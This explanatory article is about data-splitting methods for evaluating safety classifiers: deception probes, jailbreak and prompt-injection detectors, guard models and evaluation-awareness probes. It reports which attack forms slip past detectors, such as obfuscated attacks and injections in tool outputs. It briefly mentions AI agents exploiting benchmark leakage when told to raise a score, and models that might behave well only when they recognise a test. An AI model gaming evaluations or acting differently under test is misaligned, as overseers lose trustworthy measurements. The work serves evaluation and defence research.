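# Choosing the unit of independence when splitting data for safety evaluations

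## Why a random split can give the wrong answer

Many AI safety tools are classifiers or similar programs that learn from labelled examples to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, deceptive answers from honest ones, or better responses from worse. To estimate how well such a tool will work in use, its developers set aside some of the examples before training and score the tool on those alone. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how they divide the examples. The usual method is a random split, which assigns each example to the training set or the test set by chance. This is sound when every example is drawn independently from the material the tool will later face, but safety datasets seldom meet that condition. A researcher or a language model may produce hundreds of prompts from a few dozen patterns, and a random split then puts prompts from the same pattern in both sets.

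The alternative to a random split is to choose a larger unit, such as a template, a scenario, a source dataset or the language model that wrote the text, and keep all the examples from it together. This is the unit of independence, and the examples that share one value of it, such as the same template, form a group. Scores usually fall when groups stay together, sometimes by a point and sometimes by half the scale, and the drop is harder to interpret than it seems.

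### Three safety tools and their scores

A reward model gives a response a number for its quality. Developers train it on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or an AI system has marked as better. In the standard formulation, set out in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred responses get higher numbers than the others. Developers then use the model to train a language model or to pick the best of several candidate responses. They usually measure the reward model's accuracy on held-out data, and take high accuracy as a sign that it will judge well on prompts nobody has labelled. That inference is shaky even apart from how the data is split. On one benchmark, *R-Align*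 (2026) found a correlation of only 0.366 between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language models trained with it.

A deception probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on matched pairs in which the same factual statement appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement. It is commonly scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two uses for probes. Under the "weak hope", a probe is one auditing tool among several, and moderate signal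 is enough. Under the "strong hope", it supports high-confidence claims about what a model believes, so an inflated score could invalidate a whole safety argument.

Refusal classifiers, such as guard models and prompt-attack detectors, determine whether a system blocks or refuses a prompt. In the production system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system as a whole refuses 0.05% of queries. Claims about held-out performance typically pair a detection rate with a false-alarm rate. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of benign conversations. The researchers kept related conversations on the same side of the split.

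### Forty templates

A template is a fixed text with slots, such as "Write a message that persuades [person] to share [secret]". Filling the slots gives many prompts that share wording, length and usually a label. Once a classifier has learned the labels of a few, it can easily label the rest by their similarity, which has little to do with harm.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, 25 from each of 40 templates, and that 20 of the templates are harmful and 20 are benign. Suppose also that a classifier has learned nothing about harm. It can recognise templates from its training data and recall their labels, but it guesses on unfamiliar templates.

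A random 80/20 split puts 800 prompts in training and 200 in the test set. Each test prompt has 24 siblings, and on average about 19 of them land in training. Recall fails only if all 24 land in the test set too, and the chance of that is below 0.2²⁴, far less than one in a quadrillion, so the classifier scores about 100%. If we instead hold out whole templates, four harmful and four benign, the sizes are still 800 and 200, but no test prompt has a sibling in training, so the classifier guesses and scores 50%.

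Real classifiers usually learn something. Suppose this one has memorized templates but has also learned a rule about content that is right on 70% of templates it hasn't seen. Under the random split, memorization still covers nearly every prompt, and the score stays at about 100%. When whole templates are held out, with each template taking a turn in the test set, the score is 70%. The split gap is the score under the random split minus the score under a stricter one, which here is 30 points. A developer who compared the two classifiers only on random splits would not see that this one is useful and the earlier one is not.

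*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives an earlier, smaller version of this example from medicine. A classifier diagnoses Parkinson's disease from the walking speed of four hypothetical people, two healthy (1.0 and 0.4 metres per second) and two ill (0.6 and 0.2). With ten records from each person, a random split gives 100% accuracy because no ill person walks at exactly 0.4. Holding out whole people gives about 50% because the slow healthy person looks ill and the fast patient looks healthy.

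*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a task with numeric targets. Each target is the sum of a signal that a model can learn from the features (about 40% of the variance), an offset specific to the entity the row comes from, such as a user or device (about 40%), and noise (about 20%). Every entity has four rows in training and one in the public test set. Averaging an entity's training targets recovers most of its offset, which helps predict its test row but doesn't help with new entities. The benchmark tested whether AI agents would exploit this when told to improve the score, and they did in 82.5% of runs. A developer who puts rows from the same entity in both training and test sets and has an agent do the tuning should probably expect the same.

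Shared origin can be much less visible than a template. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five language models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against a chance level of 20%, and its accuracy stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the texts. Human messages can also be traced to their dataset, though less reliably. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) found that a linear probe using only the users' words, with tell-tale placeholders deleted, picked the right source among seven chat datasets 53.3% of the time, against a chance level of 14.3%. If most harmful examples in a safety dataset come from one source and most harmless ones from another, the source predicts the label. Both experiments show that such cues can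 be learned, but neither shows that any particular safety classifier relies on them.

### Other ways to divide the data

A grouped split puts each group entirely in the training set or the test set. When the groups are source datasets and each is used once as the test set, researchers call this leave-one-dataset-out. In drug discovery, researchers often group molecules by scaffold, which is a molecule's core ring structure.

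A cluster split is a grouped split for data with no column that identifies the groups. The developer measures how similar the examples are, gathers similar ones into clusters and keeps each cluster on one side of the split. A second task in the benchmark by Prasad and colleagues needs this kind of split because its rows have no identifier to group by, yet each public test row has near-copies in the training data with exactly the same target.

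In a temporal split, the model trains on examples from before a date and is tested on those from after it. Saeb and colleagues recommend dividing by time when the aim is to predict the future state of a patient whose earlier records the model has trained on. The same patient then belongs in both the training and test sets, but a random split would let the model train on records from after the ones it is tested on.

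### What a split gap mixes

The difference between two probe scores can have several causes, as results from Natarajan and colleagues show. Probes that they trained and tested within a single deception dataset, on a random 80/20 split, reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine datasets out of ten. The standard probe, trained elsewhere on simple factual statements, averaged 0.689 across the ten. The within-dataset probes could recall siblings of the test examples, faced a familiar kind of deception, and had learned from richer material than plain facts. All three advantages raise a score, but only the first is leakage, which makes a probe look better than it is, as with the 40 templates.

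A rough calculation shows how much recall can add to a score. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, studied classifiers that identify drones by their radio signals, where researchers cut a few long recordings into many short segments. Each recording has one label, so a model that can tell which recording a segment came from makes almost no errors under a random split. If the best achievable error rate on new recordings is R*, the random split understates the error rate by about R*. In the template example, R* is 30%, and so is the gap. Recall inflates the score most when the task is hard and the group is easy to recognise.

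Shulman's simulation supports this, with a complication. One feature carries a weak signal that allows about 65% accuracy on new recordings, and 19 others carry only a mark identifying the recording. With no mark, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 0.628 under a random split and 0.617 under a grouped one. With a strong mark, the scores were 1.000 and 0.497. That gap of 0.50 is larger than the 0.35 the formula allows. The extra 0.15 arises because the forest, with few recordings to learn from and a strong irrelevant mark in each, failed to learn the weak signal. The grouped score therefore measured that classifier's performance fairly but underestimated the accuracy the data could support.

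Grouping hardly matters in some datasets. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) compared random splits with splits that kept each scene whole, using satellite images cut into patches. Over 30 runs, the mean AUROC was 0.913 with random splits and 0.903 with whole-scene splits. The difference is probably small because one scene can contain both changed and unchanged patches, so recognising the scene reveals little about a patch's label.

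A gap can also appear because the held-out material is harder for every model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 newly written ones. The smallest drop in accuracy on the new prompts was 6.5 points, and one model fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Familiarity with the published prompts may explain part of the drop. But the published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the harm in a context, so a guard model that had seen neither set might well have found the new ones harder. The score should include this difficulty if the tool will face such prompts. If the held-out group is stranger than anything users will send, the gap overstates the drop to expect in use.

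Finally, grouping reduces the variety in the training set. In the template example, the grouped classifier learns from 32 templates, but the classifier the developer ships can learn from all 40 and may learn a better rule. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make the general point in *Model validation in machine learning* that testing a model trained on less data underestimates the final model's performance. Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on phone-sensor recordings of activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. The error on a new person was 27% when the model learned from one person, 9% with 15 people and about 7% with 29. Under random splits, the error was 2% throughout. The gap between the two methods shrank from 25 points to 5, and the last two points of that drop came from changing the number of folds on the same 30 people.

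*A Large Open Multi-Energy Corpus of Soil Compaction Tests, with Machine-Learning Baselines* (2026) compares random and grouped designs with equal numbers of training records, so the amount of training data cannot explain the difference in results. The variety of the data still can, because equal numbers of records can come from different numbers of sources.

### Inflated relative to which claim?

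Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the score on the kind of data the claim is about. The split gap estimates inflation only when the stricter split resembles that data. Suppose a share s of future prompts come from the 40 familiar templates and the rest come from new templates of a similar sort. The classifier with the 70% rule will then be right on 100s + 70(1 − s) per cent of them. If s is 1, the random score is correct and the inflation is zero. If s is one half, the true figure is 85%, so the random score is 15 points too high and the grouped score is 15 points too low. If real users write prompts unlike any template, the true figure may be below 70%.

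*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), by Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, debates this point using the medical example. Max Little objects that holding out a whole person can make the test data differ in kind from the training data. The model then underfits because the training data lack part of the pattern, and the score no longer estimates error on the original mixture of people. Saeb and his co-authors answer that diagnosis concerns new patients, and that a random split would let a model "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of a nose. Gaël Varoquaux formalises the choice as averaging over groups if the tool will be used on new ones, and conditioning on the group if it will be used on known ones. Little's objection applies when future data come from the same mixture. That assumption seems hard to defend for refusal classifiers, because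 attackers choose their own wording.

Splitting a dataset cannot supply a kind of data that it lacks. Cooney and colleagues tuned their lie detectors on one set of prompts and questions and tested them on another, as a careful grouped design requires. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers. For the detectors that read activations or output probabilities, the median was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on models that had learned to lie through training.

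A held-out score can also understate how well a detector performs on other data. With its thresholds fixed, Alfano and colleagues' misuse detector caught 78.7% of the harmful requests in an outside benchmark of single prompts, compared with 93.1% on its own test set. It raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, about a tenth of the 5.44% rate on its own, deliberately difficult, benign conversations. The same held-out evaluation overstated detection on one kind of data and false alarms on another, so evaluators need to establish which claim each score supports and how far it is inflated relative to that claim.

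## Prompt-attack classifiers: leaving out a dataset or an attack type

Prompt-attack classifiers screen the text that reaches a language model. Some detect requests for harmful content, some detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and others detect prompt injections (instructions that an outsider has planted in an email, a web page or other material the model will read). Developers usually pool several public datasets to cover all of these. Each dataset tends to come from one team with one way of working, and many contain only attacks or only harmless text. A random split of the pool puts every source in both the training and the test set, but developers generally want to know how well the classifier will perform on attacks from sources outside the pool.

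### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this matters, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. About 47% of the prompts were malicious, and the harmless ones included office emails from the Enron archive and everyday instructions written for training chatbots. Fomin passed each prompt through a language model, recorded the activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a linear probe on them to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

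Fomin then scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation. Five-fold cross-validation shuffles the prompts, divides them into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four, so it is a random split repeated five times. For LODO, Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17, and tested each dataset with a new probe trained on the other 16.

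On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. The chance that the probe ranks a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and the AUC on those was 0.997. These test sets also overestimated performance on unseen datasets, because they came from the same sources as the training data.

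The gap was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Under cross-validation the four models scored within 0.003 of each other, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one, but under LODO their scores ranged from 0.829 to 0.920. For every model except Llama, Fomin chose which layer to read by its LODO accuracy, so those three models' LODO scores are probably slightly too high.

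The losses on single datasets varied far more than these totals suggest. The six datasets with official test sets allow a comparison of accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy under LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
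| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so a difference of 2.5 points there could easily be due to chance. SafeGuard's accuracy really does seem to be almost uninflated, since the probe evidently learned nearly everything it needed from the other datasets.

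Some of the lost accuracy comes from using a fixed threshold. Fomin counted a prompt as malicious when its score passed 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the left-out datasets. A developer with some labelled examples from the new source could recover part of the loss by adjusting the threshold.

It is hard to predict which datasets a probe will do poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet under LODO the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench prompts and 42.8% of HarmBench prompts. The same probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at tool-using systems, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

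### What the probe learns about its sources

A probe can exploit a prompt's source only if the activations contain information about it. To test whether they do, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time on raw activations and 96.6% on the output of a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a very large set of features, with few active at once and each ideally representing one concept. In 11 of the 17 merged datasets, every prompt has the same label, so a probe can label those prompts correctly by recognising their source.

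Fomin next looked for features whose usefulness depended on a particular dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a probe trained on everything, and let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when dataset i is missing. The retention of the feature is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention ratio near 1. If the weight depends on one dataset, the ratio drops towards zero when that dataset is left out. A negative ratio means the weight has changed sign, so the feature may now count towards "harmless" instead of "malicious", for instance.

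Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 did on Gemma-3-27B. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked sound if judged only by how often they were active. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. The count depends on the cut-off, with 7 features below 0.3 and 28 below 0.7. Taking the minimum over many retrainings also makes a low value more likely by chance.

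When Fomin deleted the 14 features, the AUC moved by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

### Why the standard remedies failed

Fomin tried seven ways to stop probes from relying on the source dataset, and none changed LODO accuracy by as much as two points. One was adversarial training, in which a second classifier learns to identify the dataset while the main one learns features that prevent this. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average, but one dataset gained 13 points and another lost 9. Three schemes that reweighted datasets or attack categories in training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing malicious and harmless examples made almost no difference. Switching off the 22 dataset-dependent features on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points, while removing the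 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered it by 1.75 points.

These changes are in accuracy, so they cannot be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. They are small compared with most of the accuracy losses in the table above.

The most informative failure was the attempt to remove the 16 directions that identify the dataset. When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, accuracy fell by only 0.02 points on average over ten trials. So the directions that identify the dataset also helped the probe to recognise attacks. The attack probe's weights support this, since 9.2% of their norm lay in those directions, against 0.4% expected by chance. Removing the dataset directions raised accuracy on one left-out dataset by 21.4 points and lowered it on another by 34.4.

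This overlap is expected when one dataset is all attacks and another is all harmless text, because any real difference between attacks and harmless text is also a difference between the datasets. A method that removes whatever identifies the source will therefore also remove some of the information needed to detect attacks. Reweighting changes how much each source counts, but the source still predicts the label just as well. Fomin's tuning was not exhaustive, so a better-tuned remedy might still work. Collecting harmless and malicious prompts from the same source would address the problem more directly.

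### How far to trust the 8.4 points

The gap is not entirely an artefact of the single-class datasets. Four of the six datasets in the table contain both classes, and two of those have gaps of 18 points or more. Fomin also averaged the gap over five two-class datasets, leaving out a sixth that is 95% malicious, and got 12.5 points. This check removes single-class datasets from the scoring, but the probes still trained on them and may have picked up their shortcuts there.

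Pooling the scores can also lower the AUC under LODO, because each dataset is scored by a different probe and the pooled AUC ranks all the scores together. Suppose one probe gives the attack in its left-out dataset 0.4 and the harmless prompt 0.1, and a second probe gives the attack in another dataset 0.9 and the harmless prompt 0.6. Each probe ranks its own pair correctly, so the AUC within each dataset is 1.0. Once the scores are pooled, the attack scored 0.4 ranks below the harmless prompt scored 0.6, so one of the four pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt is wrong and the AUC is 0.75. Pooling has little effect on cross-validation, because its five probes train on nearly the same data.

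Pooling can also inflate a probe's AUC, because many of the pairs in the pooled list match an attack from one dataset with a very easy harmless prompt from another. Many of these easy prompts come from Dolly, a set of everyday instructions that the probe classified with 99.6% accuracy without having trained on it. Calculating the AUC within each two-class dataset avoids both distortions. Fomin's within-dataset AUCs range from 0.655 to 0.994.

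In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, and reported both kinds of average. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 under cross-validation. Under LODO, the mean AUC within the seven two-class datasets ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 across five probe designs, and the pooled AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. One design, a small neural network, had a mean AUC of 0.844 and a pooled AUC of 0.747, so about ten points of its apparent loss came from pooling. The remaining drop from 0.998 isn't a like-for-like comparison either, because the cross-validation AUC includes many pairs of prompts that the source alone would separate, while an AUC within one dataset includes none.

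The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to what a deployed system needs. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 97.4% of attacks under cross-validation but only 38.9% under LODO, averaged over the two-class datasets. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each left-out dataset, so the drop is not just the result of a badly placed threshold.

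This replication shares an author and many datasets with the original, so it is more an extension than an independent check. It does suggest that training on more datasets does not solve the problem. The linear probe's accuracy on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code, was 63.1% in Fomin's study, where the probe trained on 16 other datasets, and 40.4% in the replication, where it trained on 28. The training methods differed somewhat, so the extra datasets may not have caused the drop.

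LODO can also be too lenient or too harsh, as Fomin acknowledges. It is too lenient when the left-out dataset closely resembles one in the training set, as with AdvBench and HarmBench. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out all the jailbreak datasets or all the injection datasets together lowered accuracy by at most a point more than leaving them out one at a time. Fomin also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All of these were harmless, and under LODO the copy stays in the training set, so the scores on harmless datasets are probably a little too high. LODO also doesn't test a detector on attacks that people devise later.

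Leaving out a dataset is a harsh test when that dataset is less like the training data than anything the classifier will face in use. Mosscap, for example, consists of attempts to extract one password from a model with a fixed system prompt. A company whose product holds no passwords or similar secrets can learn little from a 20-point loss on it.

### Keeping the test prompts fixed

Part of any gap may come from harder test prompts. Testing on the same prompts after two kinds of training avoids this problem. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report one such comparison in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* They pooled jailbreak prompts from nine sources, removed duplicates, and split the remaining 43,523 prompts in two ways, at random and by source. The split by source used four sources for training and five for testing.

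They measured F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. On the five test sources, a fine-tuned Gemma-2B scored 0.795 after training on the other four sources and 0.997 after training on the random mixture of all nine. The test prompts were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference. But the random mixture was 70% of the whole pool, so it presumably included most of the test prompts. The 0.997 therefore probably overestimates how well the model would do on new prompts from familiar sources.

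The size of the drop depended on the type of classifier. LightGBM, a set of decision trees that here worked mainly from word and character frequencies, caught 95.9% of attacks under the random split and 26.0% under the source split. Gemma-2B caught 97.1% and 66.5%. Mamba-130M seems to have lost nothing, catching 95.6% and 97.5%.

Mamba kept its detection rate on the new sources but raised many more false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in the source-split test set, against roughly 4% of harmless prompts under the random split. Gemma flagged about 21 and LightGBM about 3. F1 barely reflects these errors because the test set also contains 3,196 attacks, so a classifier that flags every prompt gets an F1 of 0.985.

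### Withholding a type of attack

Leaving out a dataset changes many things at once, including the wording, the layout, the subject and the kind of attack. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a synthetic dataset that can be used to test some of these changes separately. Most of its 5,441 prompts combine one of 12 task templates, such as a request for a summary, with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. The instruction is malicious in some prompts and innocent in others, and both kinds appear inside the document and after it, so its position reveals little about the label.

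Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, an open text model, to classify the prompts. The model correctly classified 100% of the test prompts, which were a random tenth of the training pool. For 70.1% of them, the first 50 characters matched a training prompt exactly.

The second test used new documents, attack lines and innocent instructions. It also included three types of attack absent from training: obfuscated attacks (300 prompts), split attacks (180) and attacks in languages other than English (8). Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66.0% that labelling every prompt malicious would have scored.

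The loss came mainly from three types of prompt. In a repeat of the experiment with almost the same overall accuracy, the classifier caught all 323 attacks of familiar types, although their documents and attack lines were new. It caught 88.1% of the split attacks and 18.2% of the obfuscated ones. It did well on harmless prompts, except those in which a document contains an innocent instruction to a human reader, where it raised false alarms on 21.5%.

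Together, these figures give an accuracy of about 95% on familiar types of prompt with new documents and instructions. Separating only the documents and instructions would thus have lowered the score by about 5 points, and the new attack types account for the other 20. Nearly all of those 20 points come from the obfuscated attacks. Without them, accuracy on the remaining 929 test prompts would be about 94%. The overall accuracy of 75.5% therefore depends heavily on which types Akhi withheld and how many prompts of each the test set contains.

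Akhi then found that adding 24 examples of the missing types to the training set raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a subset made up of the obfuscated and split attacks and all the harmless prompts. Neither cutting the original training set to a quarter of its size nor changing the size of the model made a clear difference to accuracy. The improvement did not depend on repeated templates. In a further run, Akhi tested only on attacks that shared no template parts with the added examples, and the classifier caught every one.

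The 24 added examples taught the classifier to treat an unusual form as a sign of an attack. Akhi wrote 200 more prompts in new formats, half malicious and half harmless. After the additions, the classifier caught 96.0% of the malicious obfuscated prompts, up from 23.3%, but let through only 9.3% of the harmless obfuscated ones, down from 92.0%. All the added examples were attacks, so the unusual form predicted the label perfectly in training. The 96.5% result did not reveal the problem because the test subset had no harmless prompts in those forms. The single-class datasets in Fomin's pool create the same problem, because a prompt's source predicts its label.

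An attack type is new only relative to a given training set. ProtectAI v2, a public detector built on the same base model, scored 93.6% on Akhi's test set and caught all 300 obfuscated attacks, presumably because its training data covered them. But it let through only 12% of the harmless obfuscated prompts in the new formats.

### When the split uses the wrong unit

Splitting Akhi's data by document would have missed most of a weakness that splitting by attack type exposes. Released detectors give similar examples. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on BIPIA and on two sets of simulated AI-agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, where the detector reads the agent's tool outputs. Each detector's threshold allowed a 1% false-alarm rate.

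The detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, the best result of all. Its training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, but Liu tested it only on attack strings that were not among them. Including the strings it was trained on raised the figure to 97.9%, so a split by attack string would have shown less than three points of inflation. The same detector caught 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo.

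Liu's test on τ-bench helps to explain this. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in that test, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool output. It caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine. Nine instructions is a small sample, but there is no sign that having seen an attack helped. The form of the whole input seems to have mattered instead. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had trained on inputs that looked like tool outputs, and Liu found no attack text shared between its training data and any of the three benchmarks.

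A difference in difficulty between the benchmarks cannot alone explain these results. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 37.7% on BIPIA, the reverse of PIGuard's pattern. If one benchmark were just harder, both detectors should have done worse on it. Across the fifteen detectors, the ranking on BIPIA was almost unrelated to the ranking on AgentDojo (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order).

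The choice of unit matters for harmless prompts too. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) splits its data by seed family, which keeps all the variants of one original prompt together. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on the held-out split still flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Splitting by family alone would not have revealed this problem. When the researchers added difficult harmless examples to the training data, false alarms nearly vanished on test prompts that resembled the additions but stayed high on those from public collections. The researchers chose these test prompts to provoke false alarms, so the one-third rate doesn't predict the rate on ordinary traffic.

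When several units are plausible and it is unclear which matters, an evaluator can report results for more than one. *Gate AI* (2026), for example, reports results for row-wise, grouped and leave-one-dataset-out folds.

### New prompts or harder prompts?

Outside evaluators often cannot retrain a guard model and may not know what it trained on. They can still write new prompts and compare the results with those on published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* did this with 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. The best model on the published prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. The last column below gives accuracy on the harmless prompts from both sets:

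| Guard model | Published prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 94.3% |
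| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 89.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |

The results give little support for the study's suggestion that the two models with the smallest gaps may be the better choice where new attacks are likely. Both models were right only 50% to 61% of the time on either set, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They were also the worst of the nine on harmless prompts. As 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, a model that flags readily will do comparatively well on them, whether or not it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With so few new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, larger than the smallest gap.

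The mix of harmless and harmful prompts also affects the large gaps. About 40% of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. Overall, LlamaGuard-3-8B was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts and 21.8% of harmful ones. If those two rates were the same in both sets, the change in mix alone would lower its score by about 24 points, which is nearly its entire gap. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation accounts for only 3 of the 57 points, so most of its drop needs another explanation.

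Qwen3Guard may have trained on some of the published prompts or on similar ones, a possibility the study raises but cannot confirm. The new prompts were probably also harder because their intent was hidden. Published prompts can be hard too. Across all the models, the error rate was 56.9% on a set of jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023, compared with at most 27.8% in any category of JailbreakBench, a standard public benchmark, and 76.6% on the largest category of new prompts. Testing a guard model known to have trained on neither the published nor the new prompts would show how much harder the new ones are, but the study didn't include one.

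## Harmfulness and evaluation-awareness probes: when format predicts the label

A grouped split exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the held-out group. Suppose a developer wants a probe that tells test questions from ordinary user requests, and collects five benchmarks and five sets of chat messages. Every benchmark prompt is a multiple-choice question and every chat message is free text. A probe that has learned only to recognise multiple-choice questions scores 100% under a random split. It scores the same when the developer holds out each dataset in turn, because a held-out benchmark is still multiple-choice and a held-out chat set is still free text. The split gap is zero, but the probe will misclassify any multiple-choice question that a user pastes into a chat. No split of these ten datasets can reveal the problem, because none of them contains such a prompt.

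### Crossing context with format

This problem affects research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises safety tests might behave well only during them, so researchers train probes to check whether its activations distinguish the two situations. They often take evaluation prompts from benchmarks and deployment prompts from logs of real chats, and the two sets of prompts differ in format as well as purpose.

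Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a two-by-two design to separate a prompt's purpose (evaluation or deployment) from its format (benchmark or casual). Two of the four cells contain the usual prompts: benchmark questions on general knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the first messages of chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The deployment prompts in benchmark format are ShareGPT messages that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The casual evaluation prompts are the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

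Devbunova then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe trained on only the two usual cells, and the paired probe trained on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
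| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

A rule based only on format would produce 100%, 0%, 0% and 100% in the third column, and the standard probe comes close to that. It averages 51% accuracy over the four cells, compared with 98% for the paired probe. The standard probe's training data included the original versions of the rewritten messages, labeled "deployment", so familiar content didn't help once the format changed.

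Length could also have been a shortcut, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. This matching covers only the two usual cells, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter. Tone seems to matter little. When the language model rewrote the messages in a formal style but kept them as free text, the standard probe classified almost none as evaluation.

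Some of the benchmark-style rewrites also contained an answer that the language model had filled in, which Devbunova calls answer leakage. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation when these answers were present, and about 94% after Devbunova removed them. The answers had made the rewrites look less like benchmark questions, which hid part of the effect of format.

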